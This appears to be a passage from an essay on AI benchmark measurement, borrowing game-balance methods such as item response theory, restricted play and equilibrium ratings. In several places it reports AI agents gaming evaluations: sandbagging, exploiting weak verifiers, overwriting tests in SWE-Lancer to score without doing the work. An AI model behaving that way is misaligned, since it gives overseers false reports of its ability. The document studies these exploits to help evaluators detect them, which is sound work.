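Item response theory can also reduce the amount of testing needed. An evaluator learns little about a strong model from questions it will almost certainly pass, just as Riot learns little from beginners' matches about how strong a champion is when experts play it. The information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance of success. For an item with a = 1.5, this is 0.56 when the model has a 50% chance of success and only 0.11 when it has a 95% chance.

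In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) chose each question according to a model's earlier answers. The next question was generally harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during their training.

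On MMLU, their method gave steadier scores than a random selection with fifty times as many questions, and its scores better predicted how models ranked on another benchmark of the same ability. It also avoided most faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a set chosen by the method.

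However, the difficulty estimates can be too coarse for a new model. Questions that none of the original models answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model will quickly reach these questions, and evaluators can't rank them by difficulty until they refit the estimates with newer results.

### Combining several benchmarks

The same statistics can combine results from several benchmarks, but a single combined score may hide as much as a single win rate does. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were, and how they handled context-dependent harm. A model could improve on one of these and get worse on another while its average score stayed the same.

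Hofmann and colleagues also tried fitting one ability score across all six benchmarks, but this worked worse than a separate score for each. An index is easier to defend when its component scores measure closely related abilities, but evaluators should still publish those scores.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that, for several individual safety benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. It also reports that the method could detect simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. A model that sandbags crudely may fail easy questions while passing hard ones, which is unlikely for a model answering honestly.

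### Humanity's First Exam

If a benchmark stops separating models because nearly all of them pass, evaluators can write harder questions or ask for more consistency on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, takes the second approach. It has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic. In one question, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

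Four people attempted each original question without tools, and the researchers kept a question family only if at least three of them solved its original. People were right 91% of the time on the questions that remained after further checks.

Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each question. The top five answered correctly on 96–98% of single tries. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the top five averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%).

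Some drop is inevitable when a model must succeed on all 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, a 97.8% chance of success on each attempt would give only a 70% chance of 16 successes. It scored far higher because it failed a few questions almost every time and rarely failed the others. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes passed. A model may always fail a question because it lacks the ability or because the question is faulty. Occasional failures suggest that the model has the ability but doesn't use it reliably.

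Difficulty also depended on whether a person or a model was taking the exam. People did best on questions about images, the broad category where models did worst. Evaluators therefore can't safely use human results to estimate how hard a question will be for a model, any more than Riot can use beginners' results to balance professional play.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier set had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use. They also tested models without tools or an agent harness. An agent can go wrong at more points in a long task, but it may also have chances to notice and correct a mistake.

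Testing an agent on variants of a task could expose some exploits. An agent that has memorised an answer may pass the original task every time and fail when a variant changes the correct answer. But if all the variants use the same weak verifier, an agent can exploit it on all 16 attempts and appear perfectly reliable.

### Exploits that make an item look healthy

Evaluators may miss an exploit that every model uses, because the task then looks like any other easy one. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which every model, apart from the specialised judging models, gave the same answer, since these could not contribute to the fit. They separately examined the questions that every model got wrong. An evaluator worried about exploits should also inspect a sample of those that every model got right.

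An exploit that only strong models can find is harder to detect. Suppose weak and strong models both solve a task without cheating 30% of the time. When they can't, weak models find an exploit 5% of the time and strong models 80%. The weak models then pass about 34% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) and the strong ones 86% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80). If their abilities are −1 and 1, the task's estimated discrimination is about 1.25, close to that of the healthy item above, even though both groups are equally good at the real task. A program that selects the most informative questions could even pick this task over others.

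Something similar happens in real benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026), which examines flaws in multiple-choice exams, found that discrimination was lower for questions whose answers had leaked but higher for questions with shortcuts or several writing flaws. Removing questions with low discrimination would therefore tend to keep the questions with shortcuts.

The problem is worse if most tasks in a benchmark share the same exploit. Models that are good at exploiting one task will be good at exploiting the rest, so scores on the tasks will correlate well with each other. The estimated ability will then partly measure skill at exploiting the verifier, and a sound task may look like an outlier.

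Sound tasks can look faulty for other reasons too. Weak models may guess at random while strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong answer key. A verifier may also reject a good solution that only a strong model would find, as with Claude Opus 4.5's airline booking. So Land and Bikel treat their results as a list of questions for people to review.

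*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts an item as bad if it rewards skills the test isn't meant to measure. By that definition, the task with the 86% pass rate is bad, even though its statistics look good. Evaluators could detect this by reading the successful runs, or by withholding something a legitimate solution needs, such as the input data, and checking whether a strong agent still passes.

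## What a deliberately limited player can score

Game designers can also test how much a game depends on a card, a move or a skill by finding the best player that lacks it and measuring how often that player wins. Alexander Jaffe and colleagues introduced this method in 2012 as "restricted play", and Jaffe developed it further in a doctoral thesis, *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods* (2013).

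Counting how often people use something is easier but can mislead. Chess players move their knights far more often than their kings, yet a player who could never move the king would be at a serious disadvantage. A designer who relied on the counts would wrongly conclude that king moves hardly matter.

### How restricted play works

Jaffe considers games in which two players compete and one side's gain is the other's loss. Let A be a player, R a restriction, and A_R the same player forced to obey R. The impact of the restriction is the restricted player's result against A, with a tie counting as half a win:

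P(A_R wins) + ½ P(tie)

Player A knows about the other player's restriction and can exploit it. In a symmetric game, two equal players without restrictions would each score 50%. A restricted player who scores close to 50% has lost almost nothing, while a score close to zero means the missing option is nearly indispensable.

The restricted player also needs a chance to adapt. Suppose a chess program builds its attacks around its knights. If a designer stops it from moving them but doesn't let it make new plans, its results will make knights seem more important to chess than they are.

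Different restrictions answer different questions:

| Designer's question | Restriction |
|---|---|
| How much does the game depend on this card? | Play it at most k times, or never |
| How much does planning matter? | Look at most k moves ahead (with k = 0 the player chooses at random, with k = 1 it is "greedy") |
| Do players need to be unpredictable? | Randomise among at most k options |
| Do players need to react to each other? | Ignore the opponent for the first k rounds |
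| Do the different ways of winning matter? | Treat some kinds of win as losses |

### Balancing a card game about fractions

Jaffe tried the method on Monsters Divided, a card game for teaching fractions to schoolchildren. Each player has three monsters: a red one worth 1, a green one worth 1/2 and a blue one worth 1/6. Both players reveal a monster at the same time. The colours determine whether the highest fraction, the lowest or the one closest to 1/2 wins. The winner gets a trophy in the colour of the winning monster. A player wins the game by collecting three trophies of one colour or one of each colour.

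The designers wanted to add two power cards, which change a monster's fraction by adding to it or multiplying it. For each version they tried, a program calculated the best possible play for both the restricted and the unrestricted player.

| Power cards | Restricted player's result | Designers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +1/2 | Never plays green: 13.5%; never red: 7.8%; never blue: 7.4% | Green is too weak |
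| +2 | About 10.8% without any one colour | The colours are about equally strong |
| ×2/3 | Never uses the power card on its own monster: 47.4%; plays at random: 12.0% | The card is of little use on one's own monster, and random play does too well |
| ×4 | Plays at random: 3.3%; never plays blue: 6.8% | Random play is now weak enough, but blue is too strong |
| ×2/3 and ×4 | Greedy: 3.4% | The game is too harsh on simple players |
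| ×2/3 and +1/2 | Greedy: 8.0%; uses ×2/3 on its own monster as soon as possible: 23.7% | Ready for human playtesters |

The designers went through about twenty versions before the game was ready for human testers. They had no fixed limits like Riot's and relied partly on intuition. For example, they thought 8.0% was too high for a player who chose at random but acceptable for one who looked a single move ahead.

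Jaffe acknowledges several problems with using perfect players. A computer can calculate perfect play only for fairly simple games, and a restriction may hurt a perfect player much more or much less than a real one. In a game without chance or simultaneous moves, such as chess, two perfect players would reach the same result every time, so they would have no meaningful win rate to compare.

### Agents of different strength

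In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Simulation-based Strategy Analysis*, Zook, Harrison and Riedl used imperfect game-playing agents whose strength they could adjust. The agents judged a move by simulating the rest of the game many times, usually with random choices, and ran more simulations of the moves that had led to wins. An agent generally plays better with more simulations, so the researchers used the number of simulations as a stand-in for human skill.

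They applied this to a simplified version of Scrabble, in which the first player to reach 150 points wins, and to Cardonomicon, their own Magic-like card game. They could set two strong agents against each other, or a strong one against a weak one, which is hard to arrange with human testers. They looked at the length of games, how often the first player won, which actions followed one another and how many options a player had each turn. They also compared how often agents played a card with how often they could have played it. If only weak agents play a card, it may be a trap for beginners.

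Zook and colleagues' analysis depends more than Jaffe's on agents playing like people, because it also measured which actions the agents chose. Its results could therefore mislead a designer whose human players favour other strategies. Jaffe assumed only that restrictions would affect the win rates of agents and people in similar ways, and warned that even a strong agent may play very differently from a person.

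### Restricted agents in evaluations

An AI agent working on a task usually has no opponent, so its score takes the place of the win rate. If an agent without the ability under test scores well, the score doesn't show that other agents have that ability. The restricted agent's score is the benchmark's floor. Four restricted agents are cheap to build and suit many benchmarks:

| Restricted agent | What a high score may mean |
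|---|---|
| Does nothing | The starting state already counts as success, or the verifier accepts a missing answer |
| Never reads the task | One stock reply passes many tasks |
| Has no tools | The model can guess the answers or remembers them |
| Only copies files it can see | The answer, or something the verifier mistakes for it, is in the agent's workspace |

The team behind ARC-AGI-3 also tested its games with random play.

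*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns the first of these into a rule that nobody should use a metric as a headline result, or train or tune a system on it, unless a real agent scores higher on it than one that does nothing. The rule came from a project in which an agent moved code from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the behaviour of the old and new code, and counted two empty outputs as identical. The old code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 test cases. An agent that delivered no code beat the real agent on every headline metric the project had published by then.

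A restricted agent can also work without a language model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The benchmark was supposed to test retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the results, but the agent harness did all three itself. The verifier was also faulty. It checked the format of a submission and the agent's own report but never compared the records with the correct ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

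Zhang and colleagues then tried each repair alone and both together. With the better verifier and the original harness, every model still got the same score. When they left the work to the models but kept the old verifier, the scores didn't reflect which models had done it correctly. With both repairs, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models. The script's score had shown that something was wrong, but finding both causes took further tests.

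*BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, includes such checks from the start. Its developers submit an empty folder for each task, then a report that describes a complete analysis but comes with no results. Both get zero for the outcome. To make sure the verifier doesn't reject good work, they also submit the correct answers, which score about 1.0 on every task that has an answer file.

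### The do-nothing agent in τ-bench

In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. The checklist covers task design, the verifier and how developers report results, and is based on a survey of 17 benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, and the team's own experience. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed in detail, only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, met the trivial-agent requirement, because its developers had reported how well a search engine did.

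The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 tasks (38%) in the airline section of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but only 6% of those in the retail section. Because it passed the same tasks every time, it also seemed perfectly reliable.

This happens because the verifier compares the database at the end of a conversation with the database that a correct solution would produce, and for some tasks also checks the agent's replies for certain text. When an agent correctly refuses one of the impossible requests, the database does not change, and the task requires no particular text. An agent that returns immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

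Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied with everything in the database, whatever the customer had asked. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks required text as short as "4", which such a reply was bound to contain. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks, because some of them have no answer and the model acting as verifier accepted an empty reply.

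The checklist also helped them repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. For one type of attack, the verifier had counted a command as run if it appeared in a log, which inflated scores by about 32.5 percentage points. They found another fault because agents passed one kind of attack suspiciously often in trial runs.

### What has changed in τ-bench

In March 2026, Sierra, the company that develops τ-bench, released *𝜏³-Bench*, which corrects many of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra says it fixed wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the criteria for success, and it credits an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic, among others. The changes don't appear to stop the do-nothing agent from scoring in the airline section, and Sierra's announcement doesn't mention that agent.

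*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that scoring in the retail section now also uses a language model to check the conversation against written statements, though only 40 of the 114 tasks have any. Scoring in the airline section still uses only the database and the required text. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), both sections still contain many tasks in which the agent should refuse. An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass any airline task where the correct response is a refusal that leaves the database unchanged and requires no particular text.

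The floor may no longer be exactly 38%, because Sierra also changed the expected actions in some tasks. Anyone who quotes a recent airline score should run the do-nothing agent on the same version. The same applies to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the 26 tasks that Princeton researchers kept after removing those with wrong answer keys, unclear instructions and similar faults, because they didn't choose tasks based on whether a do-nothing agent would fail them.

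One fix would be to require the agent to tell the customer why it can't grant the request, though the verifier would then need to recognise many wordings of the explanation. Another would be to pair each request that the agent should refuse with a similar one that it should carry out, and give credit only for getting both right, so that an agent that does nothing would score zero.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) has pairs of this kind. In one pair, the first version ends with the agent copying a file. The second is nearly identical but tells the agent to delete the user's whole working directory. The agent should refuse to do that but still complete the harmless parts of the task.

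### Correcting a score for the floor

Suppose an agent scores 50% on a benchmark with a floor of 38%. Only 12 points of its score are above the floor, out of a possible 62:

(50 − 38) / (100 − 38) = 12 / 62 ≈ 19%

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses the same formula to combine scores from different tasks. Its floor for each task is the score of an answer that contains no information, such as an empty string or a random label.

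For τ-bench, the correction assumes that the agent passes all 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent would pass, but it may fail some of them. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 30% on the airline tasks, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%, all below the floor. If the tasks and answer keys were the same, GPT-5, which passed 15 of 50 tasks, failed at least four that it would have passed by doing nothing, and DeepSeek R1 failed at least 14. An agent can fail such a task by giving a customer a refund that the rules forbid, so refusing correctly takes some ability.

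Two agents with the same corrected score can therefore be very different:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a do-nothing agent passes (19) | 19 | 5 |
| Other tasks (31) | 6 | 20 |
| Total score | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected score | 19% | 19% |
| Actual pass rate on the other tasks | 19% | 65% |

The correction is right for Agent A, which may have done very little. It badly underestimates Agent B, which completes most of the tasks that need action but often acts when it should refuse. An airline would want to know about both. Evaluators who kept each task's result don't need the correction, because they can publish the two pass rates separately. It is more useful when only total scores are available, but its estimate is still rough.

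### Shortcuts that restricted agents miss

A restricted agent reveals only the shortcuts it happens to take, and somebody has to think of the restriction first. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found seven airline tasks in which agents came upon loopholes in the airline's written rules. A do-nothing agent would never have found these, because using them takes action. It also would not have revealed that another agent's harness contained examples taken from the test itself, which led Princeton to remove that agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025.

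Even so, one restriction can test for more than one known exploit. If an evaluator takes away an agent's tools, the agent could still raise its score by guessing, remembering the answers or finding a clue in the instructions, and the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which it will do. Evaluators should choose restrictions based on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. If the claim is that agents can investigate a customer's booking, they should test an agent that can't look up bookings. They can then use agents that search for exploits to look for shortcuts nobody has listed.

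The result also depends on how good the restricted agent is. Jaffe's program could calculate the best play under each restriction, but evaluators can only try the models they have. A weak model without tools might score 5% on tasks where a stronger model, also without tools, would score 40%. A measured floor is therefore a lower bound on what a restricted agent can score, and evaluators should measure it again when better models appear. The exception is the score of a do-nothing agent, which doesn't depend on the model.

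A limited player's low score doesn't prove that another agent earned a high score properly, either. In SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance programming jobs as tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that agents could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. An agent that did nothing would leave the tests alone and presumably fail them. Its low score would show that doing nothing doesn't earn a high score, but it wouldn't rule out tampering.

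Evaluators therefore also need to look at what agents did, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) suggests asking whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the score is misleading as a result. The answers can differ, since a verifier that gives credit for an empty file produces a misleading score even if the agent never tried to cheat.

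A task can be sound even if a restricted agent scores high on it. For example, a strong model without a calculator may do the arithmetic correctly by reasoning through it. The task can still test arithmetic, but a high score doesn't show that an agent knows how to use a calculator. To test that, evaluators could make the numbers larger until the model fails without a calculator, then check whether it succeeds with one.

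## Payoff tables between strategies, and between models and tasks

Restricted play measures what a player loses without one card or move. A designer may also want to know how complete strategies fare against one another, because players often choose a strategy by guessing what their opponents will bring. The designer can write this metagame as a payoff table, where each row is a strategy, each column is an opposing strategy, and each cell holds the row strategy's win rate against the column's.

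Suppose a game has three strategies:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 55% | 40% | 50% | 47.5% |

A has the best average. But if most people chose A, their opponents would switch to C, which beats A 55% of the time. B would then become attractive because it beats C, and after that A would become attractive again.

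In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix of strategies while the other keeps theirs. Here the equilibrium mix is 2/7 A, 1/7 B and 4/7 C, and each strategy wins half its games against it. A's win rate is 20 percentage points above half against B and 5 below half against C, so for A to win half its games overall, C must be four times as common as B. B's win rate is 20 points below half against A and 10 above half against C, so C must also be twice as common as A, which makes the ratio of A to B to C 2:1:4.

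C makes up more than half of this mix, although its plain average is below 50%, because it counters A. The plain average gives equal weight to A's games against B and C, but A is unlikely to meet B as often as C once players have noticed how badly B does against A. Real players don't necessarily settle at the equilibrium, since they have favourites and may not own every card, but it shows which strategies would still be worth playing after everyone had adapted.

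The table also shows why balance changes can backfire. Suppose the designer decides that A is too strong and weakens it, so that it beats B only 60% of the time. At the new equilibrium, A's share rises from 29% to 40%. This happens because B now does better against A, which reduces the share of C, the strategy that beats A.

If the original table also included a strategy D that won 52% of its games against each of the others, the equilibrium would consist entirely of D, because any other strategy would win only 48% against it. A would still have the highest unweighted average win rate, at 54.3%, because it beats B easily. If D won 49% instead of 52%, the equilibrium would give it no weight. Chance alone typically moves a win rate over 2,500 games by about one percentage point, and by more over fewer games, so a few hundred games per match-up wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish these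 two cases.

### Starting from the table the designer wants

Designers usually change a number and then see what happens to the metagame. Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020), in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, worked in the other direction:

1. The designer draws the target, a diagram of the strategies with the win rate wanted for each match-up, and sets a permitted range for each game parameter, such as a character's health.
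2. A program picks a value for every parameter and prepares an agent to play each strategy as well as possible.
3. The agents play one another many times, which gives an estimate of the real table.
4. The program calculates the distance between the real table and the target by averaging the squared differences.
5. An optimiser uses all the distances found so far to choose the next set of values, and the program returns to step 2 until the gap is small enough or time runs out.

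They first tried this on rock-paper-scissors with the three payoffs left blank. The optimiser found the right values within 180 rounds. It took 160 rounds for a version in which rock's win over scissors was worth half as much.

Their second game, Workshop Warfare, is a duel between robots on a grid of 25 squares. Torch has a short-range flame, Nail fires in four directions at once, and Saw damages whatever is next to it. The optimiser could change 16 parameters, including health, damage and speed, which allows about 67 trillion combinations. It tried 260 for each of two targets. In the "fair" target, each robot beats both of the others half the time. In the "cyclic" target, each robot beats one opponent 70% of the time and loses to the other 70% of the time.

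| Match-up | Fair target | Result | Cyclic target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw against Torch | 50% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| Nail against Saw | 50% | 36% | 70% | 64% |
| Torch against Nail | 50% | 52% | 70% | 69% |

Hernandez and colleagues accepted the cyclic result but not the fair one, because of Nail's poor record against Saw. The equilibria support their judgment. At face value, the figures show Nail losing to both opponents in the "fair" game, so players have no reason to choose it. In the cyclic game the match-ups are much more lopsided, but at equilibrium players would still choose each robot between 27% and 37% of the time.

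The win rates are rough, though. Each comes from 50 games, so chance could easily move it by seven points. The optimiser also kept the best of 260 noisy attempts, which favours lucky ones. A designer should replay the chosen version many more times before trusting it. The search was also slow, taking about 96 hours per experiment, including one stretch of 40 hours in which it found nothing better.

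In the fair version, every robot also died after one or two hits, and Saw's temporary damage boost lasted longer than the wait before it could be used again, so it was almost permanent. Hernandez and colleagues point out that designers might not want this. The target table covered only win rates, so the optimiser could make other aspects of the game worse to match it, much as an agent can satisfy a verifier without doing the task. A designer could narrow the permitted ranges or add match length to the target.

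Later researchers have tried to predict how a proposed change will affect the metagame before players see it. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) tests such predictions on past balance changes in Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator in which players build teams of characters.

### Google's two decks

Google used simulated play, but human designers still chose the changes to the game. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Game Development* (Kim and Wu, 2021) describes Chimera, a prototype card game in which each player strengthens a creature, the chimera, and tries to destroy the opponent's. The designers had made two decks they believed were equally strong. One generated extra "link energy", which players use to evolve the chimera, and the other relied on healing and small amounts of damage.

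A neural network learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position. It started with games of random moves, then repeatedly played against itself and trained on the results. When the best agents played the two decks against each other, the energy deck won about 60% of the time.

The game records showed two problems. Players who evolved their chimera more often usually won, but evolution happened less than the designers wanted. The T-Rex creature was also so strong that the agents played it regardless of the penalty. The designers cut the energy cost of evolving from 3 to 1 and doubled the T-Rex's recovery time, then retrained the agents. Evolution became more common and the T-Rex less dominant, but one deck still won 60% of games against the other.

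The designers read individual games and found that play was less strategic than they had hoped. They raised both players' starting health and strengthened healing, which gave the slower deck time to work. They also increased the penalties for putting creatures in the wrong place and narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest creatures. With these changes, the energy deck's win rate over a million games fell from 59.1% to 49.8%, and the healing deck's rose from 40.9% to 50.2%.

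Kim and Wu say the process took days, while playtesting might have taken months. A million games leave almost no doubt about the win rate between these agents, but people who play differently might still find one deck stronger. The study also covered only one match-up, so it doesn't show how the two decks would do in a metagame with other decks.

### Models against tasks

An evaluator can make a similar table with models as rows, tasks as columns and a score in each cell. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) treats this table as a game between two imaginary players. One picks a model and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. The second player's choices at equilibrium give each task a weight. A model's "Nash average" is its average score with those weights instead of equal ones. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one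 that spreads its weight most evenly.

Equilibrium weighting is meant to stop duplicated tasks from distorting the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three models and three tasks, then add a fourth task, 3b, that is nearly the same as Task 3. The last column below gives the equilibrium-weighted scores, which are the same with or without Task 3b.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3b | Average without 3b | Average with 3b | Nash average |
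|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.8 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.8 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

With plain averages, the near-copy reverses the ranking, moving C from last to first. The equilibrium puts 23/33 of the weight on Task 1, where C is fairly weak, and 10/33 on Task 3, where A is weak. A's rating is therefore (23 × 89 + 10 × 76)/33, or 85.06, and C's is exactly the same. Task 3b gets no weight because the player choosing models would do slightly better on it than on Task 3. If Task 3b were an exact copy, the two tasks would share Task 3's weight and the ratings would stay the same. This is mathematically guaranteed only for exact copies, and a near-copy can sometimes change the ratings a little.

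A tie between A and C makes sense because they are good at different things, and we can't tell from the table which of those things matters more.

Balduzzi and colleagues also re-ranked 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They took this as a sign that the collection had too many games suited to the programs of the time and too few that tested specifically human skills.

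### Odd tasks can take all the weight

The player choosing tasks wants low scores, so it puts weight on tasks where even good models do badly, sometimes because the task is broken. Suppose we add a fourth task to the original three, and its verifier rejects almost everything, so that A scores 3, B scores 5 and C scores 2. The equilibrium puts all its weight on the broken task, and B wins with a rating of 5. The plain averages fall to 65.3 for A, 65 for B and 63.5 for C, but the models stay in their original order.

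A task that wrongly gives every model full marks does less harm, because the player choosing tasks has no reason to pick it. Nash averaging therefore protects a ranking against some results wrongly marked as passes, but makes it much more sensitive to results wrongly marked as fails.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found similar problems in real data. On raw Atari scores, all the weight went to a skiing game because its scores are large negative numbers. When they rescaled every game's scores to between 0 and 1, as Balduzzi and colleagues had done, only 4 of the 54 games received any weight, and four of the eight agents tied for first. One of those agents, Rainbow, had beaten each of the other seven on a majority of the games, but the rating placed it level with the other three.

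They then added two players, a human and an agent that moved at random. The equilibrium again used four games, but only Breakout had been among the previous four. The human also replaced one of the agents in the tie. Adding players therefore changed both the ranking of the existing agents and, in effect, what the benchmark measured.

AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of agent task, gave an equally strange result. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. The equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks. With those weights, GPT-3.5 Turbo tied with GPT-4.

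Balduzzi and colleagues had acknowledged some of this in their paper, warning that the method takes the choice of weights away from the evaluator, that its weights can jump after a small change in the data, and that its results are only as good as the scores it is given.

### Treating tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose comparing models with voting rules from social choice theory. They treat each task as a voter whose ballot ranks the models by score. Because a ballot records only the order, scores from different tasks don't need a common scale.

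They tested nine voting rules and favour one called maximal lotteries. For each pair of models, the evaluator counts the tasks on which the first did better and subtracts the number on which the second did better. These margins form a payoff table between models, and its equilibrium gives each model a probability. A model that beats every other on a majority of tasks gets a probability of 1, as GPT-4 did on AgentBench.

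In the small example, A beats both B and C on two of the three original tasks, so A wins outright. The broken task now has one vote rather than all the weight. With only four tasks, that vote is still enough to tie B with A, but one bad vote among 54 would rarely matter.

Voting ignores the margin of victory, so a model that wins a task by half a point gets the same credit as one that wins by fifty. Maximal lotteries protect against copies of models but not copies of tasks. Adding Task 3b to the original three leaves every pair of models tied at two tasks each, and adding another copy would make C the winner. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because they want to let evaluators give important tasks more weight. That is reasonable when one team chooses the tasks, but riskier on a site where anyone can submit them.

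The result can also depend heavily on who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English and Spanish speakers compare three models. In both groups, 80% prefer Model 1 to Model 2, and 80% prefer Model 2 to Model 3. But 80% of the English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 3, while 80% of the Spanish speakers prefer the reverse. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, Model 1 gets a probability of 100%. If they cast 49%, Models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and Model 2 gets 1%.

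Khalaf and colleagues instead choose the probabilities that give the best result under the least favourable mix of groups. They tested this on votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, grouping the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary method selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while theirs spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. This improved results for the worst-served group and made them slightly worse for the best-served groups. The method would help a company that can offer several models, but a customer who needs just one still has to decide which group matters most.

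### Rewarding tasks that separate models

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) kept the equilibrium but changed the task player's payoff. In their three-player game, two players each pick a model, and the third picks a prompt and gets a higher payoff when the two models' answers differ in quality. The third player gains nothing from a prompt on which every model does equally badly.

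Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, and compared it with Elo, a chess rating system that gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. They then added copies of prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro look bad. Gemini had dropped sharply in the Elo ranking after 250 copies, but was still first in the equilibrium ratings after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers, so, as they caution, it may have come first partly because it favored its own writing. The test still shows that the equilibrium ratings resist copied prompts, whether or not Gemini is the best model.

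They also simulated what might happen if developers kept releasing whichever model would rate highest. The models became increasingly specialised in the skill that the prompts tested most often when Elo was used, but improved across a range of skills when the equilibrium ratings were used.

A game with three players can have many equilibria that give different ratings, so the method has to choose one consistently. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice. It finds the most stable equilibria, those in which a player loses most by departing from the agreed mix of strategies, and rates each model by the change in payoff from switching to it. All such equilibria give the same ratings, and adding exact copies of a model or task doesn't change those ratings.

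Marris and colleagues applied this to 18 tasks from LiveBench, a language-model benchmark. They find it unsatisfying to rate models against the hardest tasks, so their task player gains from the difference between two models' scores. In the earlier example, this player could gain at most 3 points from the broken task but up to 23 from Task 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first, each strong in a different area. Claude was good at writing code, for example, and Gemini at summarising.

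This works well for tasks that every model fails, but it doesn't help with faults that affect models unequally. If a verifier rejects one strong model's correct answers because of their format, the task separates the strong models well and may gain weight. An exploit that only some models find can have the same effect, and it can also make a task look informative in item response theory. Liu and colleagues report that a small subset of prompts still has a large influence on their ratings, so one faulty prompt in that subset could distort the ratings considerably.

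### Contests between agents

A payoff table is most useful when agents compete directly, because each agent's result then depends on its opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo can't represent a cycle, and it wrongly predicted that the second version would probably beat the first. Anyone choosing a program to play against a known opponent would need the table.

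Copies distort Elo in contests too. In another of their examples, three agents form a cycle in which each wins 90% of its games against the next, so all three have the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of one agent raises the rating of the agent it loses to by 63 points and lowers the rating of the agent it beats by 63, although no agent plays differently. A developer who enters several versions of one model in a tournament could unintentionally shift other models' ratings in this way.

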